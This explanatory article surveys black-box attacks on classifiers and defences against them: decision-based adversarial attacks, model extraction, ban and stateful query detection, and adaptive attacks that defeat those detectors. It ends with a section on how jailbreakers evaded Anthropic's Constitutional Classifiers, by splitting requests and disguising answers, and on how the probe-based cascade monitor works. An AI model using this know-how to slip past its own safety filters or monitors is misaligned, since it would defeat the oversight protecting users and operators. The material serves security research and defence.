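HopSkipJump comes close to the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation budget of 0.5 with 1,000 queries and is well within it with 5,000. A version designed for ℓ∞ distance stayed within 8/255 on about 70% of CIFAR-10 images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same. When the attacker chose which wrong answer to produce, HopSkipJump needed between 5,000 and 10,000 queries on CIFAR-10 to match Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, and on ImageNet it couldn't match that attack within 25,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may get stuck because it starts from an arbitrary picture of the chosen class.

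More recent attacks often search over directions instead of images. The attacker can use binary search to find the distance to the boundary in any direction from the original, and then looks for the direction with the shortest distance. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to this search. Its method estimates the gradient slightly ahead of the current direction, along the path the search has been following. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, it used queries more efficiently than 13 earlier attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026) also searches over directions, but for the harder task of making the classifier give a specific wrong answer.

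### What does theory say about the number of queries?

In 2005, before anyone had attacked deep networks, Lowd and Meek studied this problem for a spammer who wants the smallest change that gets a message past a linear filter. Their method finds a point between an accepted and a rejected message where the filter's decision changes, then measures the filter's weights with one search per feature, much as in the three-pixel example. The number of queries is proportional to the number of features, D, times the number of halvings in each search.

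Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended this in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) to filters for which either the blocked inputs or the allowed ones form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. They also showed that the attacker doesn't need to work out the filter's boundary. Learning the shape of an arbitrary convex set can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, but finding one good way past the filter can take far fewer.

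Suppose the blocked set is convex, and the size of a change is its ℓ1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all the features. With two features, the inputs within a given distance of the original form a diamond. If the filter blocks all four corners, it must block everything between them, so no change within that distance can work. If it allows a corner, the attacker has found a way through. With D features the diamond has 2D corners, and the attacker can search by halving for the smallest distance at which the filter allows a corner. For 3,072 features, ten halvings narrow a thousandfold uncertainty about that distance to about 1%, so the attacker needs at most 61,440 queries. It also follows that the smallest change that works alters just one feature.

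When the allowed set is convex instead, as for an anomaly detector that accepts only inputs near some normal value, checking the corners is no longer enough. Nelson and colleagues use random walks, which need on the order of D⁵ queries. Theorists call this efficient because the number of queries doesn't grow exponentially with D, but for 3,072 features it is about 3 × 10¹⁷.

The picture changes completely for straight-line (ℓ2) distance and a convex blocked set. To be sure of getting within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible change, any method needs at least

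α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where α = (1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1).

If the attacker accepts a change up to twice the smallest possible one, ε is 1 and α is 4/3. With 3,072 features, the attacker would then need more than 10¹⁹¹ queries.

For example, suppose the filter blocks a ball of radius 2 around the attacker's input, with a slice cut off one side. The flat face left by the cut is 1 from the centre, so a change of just over 1 in the right direction would get past the filter. But the attacker doesn't know which direction that is. Concentration of measure protects the filter here, because in high dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the right one. The rest of the boundary is equally round everywhere, so probing it doesn't reveal where the cut is.

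No useful guarantee is possible for boundaries of arbitrary shape. A filter might allow one tiny pocket of inputs near the attacker's original, and queries elsewhere wouldn't reveal it. Trained image networks are evidently far from these worst cases, since HopSkipJump finds adversarial images about as close to the originals as white-box attacks do on CIFAR-10. Nelson and colleagues also favour the attacker by assuming that the filter never changes and that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values, whereas a spammer has to write an email that produces them.

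### Can the attacker copy the classifier?

An attacker can use the answers to train a substitute model that imitates the target, instead of searching for one adversarial example at a time. Brendel and colleagues describe a method that Papernot and others published in 2017. The attacker generates artificial inputs, asks the target to label them, trains a network on the labeled inputs and runs a white-box attack on that network. Because of transfer, some of the adversarial examples also fool the target. The method worked well on simple images such as MNIST digits, but when Brendel and colleagues wrote, nobody had shown that it worked on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

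Substitutes trained on data like the target's can do better. In one set of experiments that Brendel and colleagues cite, adversarial examples made for several substitutes at once fooled the target up to 100% of the time. But training a network on adversarial examples from other networks was an effective defence against transfer in a 2017 competition.

An imperfect copy can also reduce the queries a direct attack needs. By the formula for flat boundaries, a substitute's gradient that has a cosine of 0.3 with the true direction is as accurate as an estimate from 480 random probes, and computing it takes no queries. Chen and colleagues mention a variant of the Boundary Attack that combined random steps with a substitute's gradient and needed far fewer queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) applies the same idea to the search over directions.

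### Can labels reveal a network's exact parameters?

Cryptographers have pursued the more ambitious goal of recovering the parameters themselves. They study networks built from ReLU neurons, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so its decision boundary consists of flat pieces, and the bends between them show where neurons switch.

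Suppose a classifier with two inputs answers "yes" when y + max(0, x − 1) is greater than 2. An attacker who repeatedly halves the gap between a "yes" input and a "no" input finds the boundary at y = 2 when x is 0 or 0.5, at y = 1.5 when x is 1.5, and at y = 1 when x is 2. The level and sloping pieces of the boundary meet at x = 1, where the hidden neuron, max(0, x − 1), switches on.

Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, turned this idea into a method for deep networks:

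1. Follow the decision boundary from many starting points until it bends, and measure its tilt on both sides of each bend.
2. Find groups of bends that belong to the same neuron. For a neuron in the first layer, they all lie on one flat surface, whose position gives the neuron's weights except for their scale and sign.
3. Work out the sign, which determines the side of the surface on which the neuron is active.
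4. Use the recovered layer to calculate its output for any input. Seen from there, the surfaces of the next layer's neurons are flat too, so the attacker can repeat the process.

The main obstacle was finding each neuron's sign. The best previous attack tried every combination of signs, which would mean 2²⁵⁶ possibilities for a layer of 256 neurons. Its largest demonstration had four neurons. Carlini and colleagues instead move along the boundary in both directions from a bend. The neuron affects later layers more on the side where it is active, so the attacker tends to reach a bend caused by a later layer sooner on that side. This doesn't always happen, so the attacker has to take a vote over many bends. If each vote is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 votes give 99% confidence.

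They recovered the 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons. However, they tested the steps separately and took shortcuts that a real attacker couldn't. They assumed that all the earlier layers had been recovered perfectly, computed the tilt of the boundary from the network itself instead of from queries, and left out the time needed to group the bends, which they estimated at weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made the grouping faster by several orders of magnitude and extended it to LeNet-5, a small convolutional network.

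Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found a deeper problem in trained networks, where some neurons are almost always active. The number of queries needed to see one switch off can grow exponentially with depth, and a copy that ignores the neuron will be wrong. They leave such a neuron's weights until later and recover its combined effect from bends in the next layer. The copy then gives the same answers as the original as long as the neuron stays active.

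In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, the same researchers, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), carried out the first complete attack on trained deep networks using labels alone. They found the signs by comparing the tilts already measured at about 50 bends per neuron, so this step needed no extra queries. They tested the attack on networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

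| Attack | Hidden neurons | What it demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Best attack before Carlini and colleagues | 4 | Tiny networks with two possible answers |
| Carlini and colleagues, original version | 832 | Separate steps on a trained network, with the shortcuts above |
| Carlini and colleagues, updated version | 96 | Complete attack on an artificial, untrained network with specially chosen weights |
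| Ito and colleagues | 64 or 96 | Complete attack on trained networks |

The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. Those inputs were random static, so the figures don't directly measure agreement on pictures.

The attack needed about 5.3 billion queries for the networks with 64 hidden neurons and 106 billion for those with 96. Nearly all of them went into finding and measuring bends, at roughly 265,000 queries per bend. In principle, far fewer might be enough. The smaller network has about 13,500 parameters of 17 bits each, or 230,000 bits in total. An answer that picks one of ten classes carries up to 3.3 bits, so by this count about 70,000 answers could be enough. The attack used more than 70,000 times as many.

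These attacks also assume that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers and can submit any input values with high precision. A service that accepts only ordinary image files, with 256 brightness levels, doesn't allow such precise inputs. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks whose design the attacker doesn't know. Even so, a standard ImageNet classifier has tens of millions of parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the networks that Ito and colleagues copied in full.

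### Is hiding the parameters still worthwhile?

An attacker who has a good copy of the classifier can search for adversarial examples without contacting the service, so a limit on queries has no effect on this stage. The attacker can compute the copy's gradient, run a white-box attack with thousands of steps and test the results on the copy. The attacker then submits only the finished input, which will nearly always work if the copy is almost exact. A rough copy can also be enough. If each adversarial example has an independent 20% chance of fooling the real classifier, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten will succeed.

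Keeping a classifier's parameters secret therefore protects it less than one might expect, but it forces the attacker to send queries, which take time and which many services charge for. Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, the attacks described above would take the following times.

| Goal | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
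| Fool a CIFAR-10 network with a median change of 0.56 (HopSkipJump) | 1,000 | 33 seconds |
| Reduce the median change to 0.13 | 20,000 | 11 minutes |
| Run the Boundary Attack on an ImageNet photograph until it stops improving | 1.2 million | 11 hours |
| Copy a network with 64 hidden neurons | 5.3 billion | 5.6 years |
| Copy a network with 96 hidden neurons | 106 billion | 112 years |

At 5,000 queries per image, 5.3 billion queries would be enough to make about a million adversarial examples. An attacker who only wants to fool the classifier would do better to use a substitute model or attack directly than to extract the classifier exactly. Exact extraction is mainly a threat to companies that want to keep a valuable model to themselves.

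The queries can also alert the defender. HopSkipJump sends hundreds of nearly identical images in each round, and about half of them get the answer that the attacker is trying to avoid. Someone testing a content filter this way would trigger it hundreds of times for each success. The attack also needs a starting input that already gets the desired answer, and it needs inputs that can change in tiny steps, such as pixels rather than words.

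### Is an ensemble harder to map than a single classifier?

The direct attacks use only the final answer, so they work on an ensemble without modification, even if the attacker doesn't know how many members it has. A more complex classifier isn't necessarily harder to attack. After 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump's median change to an image was 0.56 for a network with 20 layers and 0.48 for one with 121.

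The rule for combining the members makes more difference. If each detector has a flat boundary and the system blocks whatever any of them flags, the allowed inputs are those on the right side of every boundary, and they form a convex set. A search that keeps moving closer to the original can't get stuck on such a set, because every allowed input except the nearest has closer allowed inputs around it. If the system instead blocks only what every detector flags, as a cascade does, the blocked set is convex, and the worst-case number of queries for such sets is exponential for ℓ2 distance. A handful of flat detectors would usually be much easier to search than that worst case, since a fair share of random directions leads to each of their boundaries. Still, blocking whatever any detector flags makes the attacker change the input more, but also gives the search a simpler shape.

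Corners can slow the search down. In the earlier example of three detectors, each assigned its own coordinate, the nearest input that fools all of them lies where their three boundaries meet at right angles. Only one in eight random probes around that corner gets the answer "allowed", so the typical answer carries less information. Extending the calculation for a flat boundary to a corner where k boundaries meet shows that the attacker needs

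(2ᵏ − 1)/k

times as many probes for an equally good estimate. That is 2.3 times as many for three detectors, 6.2 for five and 102 for ten. But the attacker can avoid the corner by measuring each boundary at a place where the others are far away. The total then grows only in proportion to the number of detectors.

In principle, an attacker should also be able to copy an ensemble. Four networks with 16 neurons per layer whose outputs are averaged behave exactly like one network with 64 neurons per layer, in which many of the weights are zero. To extract it, the attacker would have to find bends for four times as many neurons as in one of the small networks.

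An ensemble that picks a member at random can mislead a search by halving, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. The attacker can correct for this by repeating each query. If the ensemble picks again for each repeat and the more common answer comes up 90% of the time, the majority of five repeats matches that answer 99% of the time, and a search of 20 halvings takes 100 queries instead of 20. If the ensemble always uses the same member for the same input, the attacker learns nothing from repeats but could still submit slightly different inputs and take the majority of those answers.

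## Can probing be stopped by limiting or tracking queries?

A service's operator can hinder probing in four ways. A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. A ban closes an account once the classifier has flagged a set number of its queries as forbidden. A stateful defence stores past queries and looks for attack patterns across them. The operator can also make each answer less informative by delaying it, adding noise or giving no reason for a refusal.

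A rate limit only slows the attacker down. At 1,000 queries a day, the HopSkipJump attack that took 33 seconds at Google's limit would take a day, and copying the network with 64 hidden neurons would take about 14,500 years. A daily limit can therefore rule out exact copying for an attacker with few accounts, but it barely delays someone who wants a single adversarial example. A limit of ten queries a day would make the HopSkipJump attack take 100 days but would also shut out many honest users.

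### How much does a ban cost an attacker?

Suppose an attack needs N queries, the classifier flags a share p of them, and the service closes an account after b flags. The attack then uses up about

Np/b

accounts. With 10,000 queries, half of them flagged, and a ban after ten flags, that makes 500 accounts, each of which lasts for about 20 queries.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing by counting all queries alike. They write the cost of an attack as

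(all queries) × c₀ + (flagged queries) × c_flagged,

where c₀ is the basic cost of a query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. If a ban is the only penalty, c_flagged is the price of a new account divided by b. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 image queries in 2019, according to Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. If a new account costs $5, the 10,000 queries above cost $15 and the 500 accounts cost $2,500.

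Existing attacks do badly by this measure. Debenedetti and colleagues ran six of them on an ImageNet network and counted a query as flagged if the network gave it the label the attacker wanted to avoid. Between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged, depending on the attack. The Boundary Attack had the highest share, and HopSkipJump's was close to half.

An attacker can reduce the number of flags by searching differently. Finding where a line crosses the boundary resembles a classic puzzle, in which someone has to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. Each broken egg corresponds to a flagged query. To locate the crossing to within a thousandth of the line, the attacker has these options:

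| Search | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the gap each time | 10 | about 5 |
| Start on the allowed side and move one small step at a time | up to 1,000 | 1 |
| Take large steps until the first flag, then small ones | up to about 64 | 2 |

This saving applies only to searches along a line. HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries for random probes that estimate a direction, and about half of those get flagged whatever the attacker does. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced the probes with careful line searches, which cut the number of flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but added about 1.1 million allowed ones. At Google's price, the added queries cost roughly $5 for each flag avoided, so the change would be worthwhile only if a flag cost the attacker more than that. A rate limit makes a ban more effective because it stops the attacker from replacing a few flagged queries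 with huge numbers of allowed ones.

Another attack, RayS, looks for a small ℓ∞ change and relies more on line searches. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, the original version needed 225 queries per image, of which 172 were flagged. The modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this with Meta's published policy, which stops an account from posting for a day after seven violations. If the attacker drops each account at that point, the original attack uses 25 accounts per image and the modified one uses 12. The changes to the images had an ℓ∞ size of 32/255, which is large enough to notice. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, have since studied the same problem for decision-based attacks in general.

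### What does the cost model assume about identity?

The figure of 500 accounts assumes that the service can't connect a new account with a banned one. The attacker loses the account but keeps everything learned about the boundary. If the operator could recognise the same person behind every account, the attack would end after about 20 queries, which is too few for any of the attacks above. Otherwise, a ban only forces the attacker to get a new identity, so its strength depends mostly on what that identity costs. An email address costs much less than a phone number or a credit card.

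The model also assumes that flags never expire. If they expired after a month, an attacker who stopped at nine flags a month could send about 18 queries a month from each account without losing it. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take 46 years with one account but less than six months with 100.

Flags have to expire, or the service will eventually ban honest users who send many requests. An honest user whom the classifier wrongly flags on 0.05% of requests will get an average of 0.5 flags per 1,000 requests. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting ten or more flags in 1,000 requests is about one in six billion. But over 20,000 requests, the same user will get ten flags on average.

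Some honest users trigger far more false alarms than average because of what they ask about. A filter might flag 2% of a toxicologist's questions about poisons. At that rate, 1,000 questions would produce 20 flags, and the service would close the account about halfway through. If 1% of a million users are in this position, the service bans nearly 10,000 honest people, even though its average false alarm rate is low.

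The operator could instead ban accounts based on the share of their queries that are flagged, and set the threshold well above the toxicologist's 2%. But an attacker can dilute the flags with harmless queries. Keeping 5,000 flags to 2% of the total takes 250,000 queries, which would cost $375 at Google's price, much less than the $2,500 for 500 accounts at $5 each. Alternatively, the operator could verify specialists and give them a higher limit, but this would make a stolen specialist account valuable.

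### How does a stateful defence recognise an attack?

A ban ignores allowed queries, however suspicious they look together. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed to use them too, since most attacks send long runs of nearly identical images. Their detector works in three steps:

1. Store each query. A neural network, the similarity encoder, turns the image into 256 numbers, and the service keeps these in a separate history for each account.
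2. Compare each new query with that history. The detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries and averages their distances from the new one.
3. Apply a threshold. If the average is too small, the service treats the queries as an attack and closes the account.

They set the threshold so that only 0.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 training images would trigger the detector. Shifting a picture slightly can greatly change its pixel distance from the original, so they trained the encoder to give shifted or brightened copies of a picture similar numbers.

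The Boundary Attack made 14,720 queries on average against this defence and set it off 288 times, almost exactly the maximum possible. Zheng, Feng and colleagues used the same kind of detector against people who hijack a model for a different task. In *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), they point out that a detector that compares each query with k earlier ones can fire at most once in k + 1 queries. With k = 50, an account lasts for at least 51 queries. A plain ban after ten flags would close the account after about 20 queries if half of them are flagged, so the simpler measure can be stricter for a content filter. The stateful defence, however, also works against an attacker who avoids flags, and on services that have no forbidden class.

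Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tested attackers who disguise each query so that successive images look less alike. The best disguise, made by a neural network, succeeded on 76% of images and set off the detector 97 times per success. When the detector compared images by pixel distance instead of using its encoder, the same attack set it off only 12 times.

They then considered an attacker who wants to keep a single account and somehow knows when the detector is about to flag the attack. If the service stores queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait for them to expire 97 times, which takes more than a year. If it stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can displace the old ones by submitting unrelated images. This costs about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 on an undefended service. Storage costs the operator at most $0.14 a month for even the heaviest user.

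Keeping a separate query history for each account is useless against an attacker who switches accounts often enough. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those of all users. It rounds the image's pixel values to coarse steps and slides a small window over the result. For each window it computes a hash, a short code that changes completely if anything in the window changes, and it keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint. The service rejects a query if about half of the hashes in its fingerprint match those of an earlier query.

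For example, suppose the rounding step is 50 and an attacker raises every pixel value by 1. Only about one value in 50 then rounds to a different number. A window of 20 values has a 67% chance of staying the same (0.98²⁰), so most of the fingerprint doesn't change.

In an early version of the tests, Blacklight detected four of five attacks within two to six queries and the fifth, the Boundary Attack, within 40. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in the first four attacks, and no attack succeeded when it rejected every query it flagged. Li and colleagues contrast this with less than 2% for the older detector, but that detector's design limits it to flagging one query in 51, which is just under 2%.

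PIHA, a similar defence from Pusan National University, uses a fingerprint meant to survive small changes and colour shifts. It blurs the image, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in each 7-by-7-pixel block and records how each block compares with its neighbours. Like Blacklight, it keeps a single query history for all users.

### Do stateful defences withstand adaptive attackers?

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that stateful defences, which track queries, mostly don't stop probing. Whenever a defence rejects a query, the attacker learns something about which queries it counts as similar. Feng's group modified six known attacks to use that information, without assuming which defence was in place. The table gives the success rate of the best attack that uses only the classifier's labels, before and after the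 modification. IIoT-SDA is a stateful defence for a malware detector.

| Defence | Data | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 98% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 93% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 95% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 91% | 100% |

The modified attacks sometimes needed many more queries than attacks on an undefended classifier, but at commercial prices the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per adversarial example. Combining Blacklight and PIHA didn't help much either, since one adaptive attack succeeded against the pair on 95% of images.

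The attackers didn't need to disguise their queries to beat the detector of Chen, Carlini and Wagner. They ran ordinary attacks and replaced each banned account, using between 2 and 21 accounts per image. HopSkipJump made 1,063 queries and used 21 accounts, which matches the limit of 51 queries per account, while SurFree made 146 queries and used three. The detector worked as well as its design allows, but attacks had become so efficient that a limit that let each account make 50 queries before a ban was too high.

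A small test on text gave a similar result. Blacklight cut the success rate of an attack that swaps synonyms in film reviews from 100% to 0%, but an adaptive version of the attack raised it to 78%. The adaptive version changed about 20% of the words, so it is less clear that the altered reviews kept their meaning.

### Can a stricter threshold solve the problem?

A stricter threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more legitimate ones. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, its false positive rate on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service that receives a million legitimate queries a day would then wrongly reject 9,000 of them instead of 2,000. Even at the higher threshold, every adaptive attack succeeded more than 63% of the time.

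Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. In the simplest case, each image is a single number. The defence rounds it to the nearest whole number and treats two queries as similar if they round to the same one. Honest images cluster around different whole numbers, and the attacker adds random changes with standard deviation β to one of them. If the false positive rate is α, the defence can detect at most a share

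1 − 2(1 − Φ(0.5/β))(1 − α)

of the attacker's probes, where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below t. With α = 0.1%, the limit is 95% for β = 0.25 and 68% for β = 0.5. Accepting a false positive rate of 10% would raise the second figure only to 71%.

They have a more general theorem for any measure of similarity that roughly preserves distances. Its limit drops noticeably below 100% only when a probe is about as far from the original image as two unrelated images are from each other. Real attacks use much closer probes, for which the limit stays near 100%, so the measurements are better evidence. On samples of up to a million images, Blacklight and PIHA could catch more probes only by flagging more legitimate images, and this tradeoff worsened as the probes spread out. On ImageNet, both did poorly once the probes' standard deviation exceeded 0.01.

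Hooda and colleagues found that spreading probes widely gave the attacker a worse estimate of the direction to move in. A stateful defence can therefore slow an attack even when it fails to detect it, which fits the extra queries that Feng's group needed.

The false positive rate measured on unrelated photographs may also understate the rate in real use. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that stills from a security camera are nearly identical even when there is no attack. A history shared by all users can also produce false positives on popular pictures, which thousands of honest people may upload on the same day.

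### Do other signals work better than similarity?

Recent detectors look for other signs of an attack. *Mind the Gap* (2025) analyses how a query changes from one submission to the next. Closeness to the decision boundary could be another sign, because an attack has to stay near the boundary, while images from a security camera would not be expected to. *Enhancing Stateful Detection* counts a query as close when the classifier's two highest class probabilities are nearly equal.

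The clearest improvement so far comes from malware detection. Malware classifiers often describe a program by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as which system functions it uses. An attacker can add many features from harmless programs in one step without breaking the malware, so successive queries may not look very similar. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) uses a small model to make a decision from several signals: the query's distance to earlier queries, the number of features it shares with them, its total number of features, and how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress and restore ordinary inputs, so it does poorly on unusual ones.

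Attackers who saw only the labels evaded MalProtect at most about 18% of the time, compared with more than 60% in most cases for earlier stateful defences. Attackers who also had the training data evaded MalProtect at most about 20% of the time. MalProtect typically detected an attack after two to seven queries, and its false positive rate stayed close to that of the classifier alone.

Rashid and Such also tested an attacker who knew how MalProtect works, and this attacker did no better. The test is weaker than it seems, because the attacker chose features by rules of thumb and didn't use gradients to fool the autoencoder and the classifier together. MalProtect's most influential signal compares the autoencoder's error on a single query with its errors on the training data. That check doesn't use past queries, and Warren He and colleagues broke several detectors that examine single inputs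 by attacking them jointly with the classifier.

MalProtect stores only the last 10,000 queries from all users. A service that receives 1,800 queries a minute would fill that history in less than six minutes, so an attacker could wait for their earlier queries to drop out. A longer history would take proportionally longer to search. Checking 10,000 queries took about half a second, so without a faster method, checking ten million would take several minutes for each new query.

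Similarity is harder to define for language models, because a defence has to compare meanings instead of wording, and honest users also rephrase questions after a refusal. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) adds that the defence must cover all users' traffic, as Blacklight does for images. The paper found that one such design, which groups related queries, doesn't stop an attacker who keeps revising a request until the model answers it.

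### Does it help to make answers less informative?

Hiding the classifier's scores is the simplest step, and it forces the attacker to use a decision-based method. Giving no reason for a refusal helps a little more, because the attacker can't tell whether the classifier or the stateful defence rejected the query. MalProtect does this by answering "malware" whenever it detects an attack, so the attacker may mistake the defence's rejections for information about the classifier's boundary.

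Delaying answers slows attacks that need one answer before they can choose the next query. On a CIFAR-10 image, HopSkipJump begins each round with a binary search of about 18 steps. If every answer took a day, the search alone would take about 18 days per round, although the attacker could send all of a round's random probes at once. An app store can make developers wait a day for a decision, but a chatbot has to reply to its users promptly.

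The operator can delay bans so that their timing reveals less. Chen, Carlini and Wagner consider an attacker who deliberately gets accounts banned to learn which queries the detector treats as similar. If the service bans an account immediately, the timing can reveal about 5.6 bits of information. If it waits until the account's number of queries reaches the next power of two, the timing reveals at most 4.4 bits. However, the delay gives the attacker extra queries from each account, so a direct attack might need only half as many accounts.

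Random answers do surprisingly little. Suppose the service reverses each answer with probability q. The average of HopSkipJump's probes still points in the right direction, but the attacker needs

1/(1 − 2q)²

times as many of them. At q = 10%, that is only 1.6 times as many, while one in ten honest users gets a wrong answer. Feng and colleagues add that random labels share the weakness of other random defences, since an attacker can resubmit the same forbidden image until it gets through.

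Noise added to the input is better targeted at attackers. Most honest inputs are far enough from the boundary that a little noise doesn't matter, but an attacker's probes are right beside it. If the boundary is flat and the noise moves an input ten times as far towards or away from it as a typical probe does, the attacker needs about 101 times as many probes. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* studies this defence. The attacker can respond with larger probes, which work as long as the boundary is fairly flat over that distance. Larger probes also look less alike, which makes a stateful defence less effective too.

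### Which attacks do these measures miss?

None of these measures affects an attack that someone prepares entirely on another classifier. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this and suggest combining their detector with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other networks. In their test, this reduced the success of a strong transfer attack from 59% to 16% but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%.

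Many attacks combine offline work with a few queries. An attacker who trains a substitute model on the target's answers will have some queries flagged, but an attacker with a public dataset can do most of the training without those answers. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers needed fewer queries when they first prepared an adversarial input on a substitute and then refined it on the real service. The team's stateful defence still detected this attack but was less effective against it.

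Looking for similar queries doesn't stop an attacker who doesn't care which input gets through. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Chen, Carlini and Wagner defended was 92% accurate, so someone who submits unrelated photographs, which looks exactly like ordinary use, can expect the first error after about 13 queries.

A ban also comes too late if an early attempt succeeds. Suppose each prepared input has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, and the service closes an account after ten flags. One account then gives the attacker about a 10% chance of success, and 50 accounts give more than 99%. If the inputs have little in common, a stateful defence doesn't change these figures.

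Attackers also need to do the search only once. Someone who has used up 500 accounts to find an input that works can share it, and the next person needs a single query. The operator then has to fix the classifier, and the stored queries from the original search may be the best training data for the repair.

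## How have layered safeguards on deployed language models held up?

Companies that offer powerful language models usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen conversations with separate classifiers, search stored conversations for misuse, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. The best-documented of these safeguards is Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its Claude models to stop them from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published the design of two generations of these filters and counted how often paid attackers got past them.

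### How do Constitutional Classifiers work?

The "constitution" is a set of rules in plain language about what Claude may and may not help with. It allows college chemistry homework, for instance, but not the synthesis of the most tightly controlled chemicals. Anthropic generates artificial examples from these rules and trains the classifiers on them.

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to read the prompt and another to read the answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the two classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

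*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers exploited the separation between the two classifiers. Some hid a request in pieces among harmless material. Others had the model disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the prompt. Glukhov and colleagues had warned about coded answers of this kind. The attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, but only 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

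The 2026 version replaces the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and the answer together. It reads the prompt first, then checks the answer a few tokens at a time as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway. The exchange classifier took 50% more computation than the pair because a larger classifier had to read the answers.

To reduce the computation required, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A classifier about a third of the size screened every exchange and passed roughly 10% of them to a larger one, which decided whether to block. Together with newer classifiers and more efficient software, this cut the computation by a factor of 5.4.

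The final system uses a probe for the first stage instead of a small classifier. The probe is a simple formula that turns Claude's internal activity into a score. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to an external classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × (probe score) + 0.45 × (classifier score).

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0, and the probe gives a score of 2. The answer then gets through only if the external classifier scores the exchange below −2.4, meaning the classifier is fairly confident that it is harmless. As in other cascades, an attacker who gets past the first stage never faces the second, so the designers set a low threshold for the probe. Out of a million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the external classifier, and the system blocks about 500, or one for every 110 sent.

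### What does the probe add?

As Claude writes each token, its layers produce numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

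Training the probe is harder, because each training exchange has one label but the probe must score every token. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would teach the probe to score those as harmful too. One of the two ways the researchers dealt with this was to average the score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a block. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −1, the average is about −0.4, which is still on the harmless side.

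They also gave each position in the text a weight in the training loss proportional to exp(z), where z is the averaged score. If a position in the harmless opening has z = −3 and one in the harmful part has z = 3, the first gets only 0.25% of their combined weight, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In an entirely harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the weight on any position the probe confidently scores as harmful.

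Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks by people whose exchanges were not in the classifiers' training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got past the probe. It did better than the small external classifier and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

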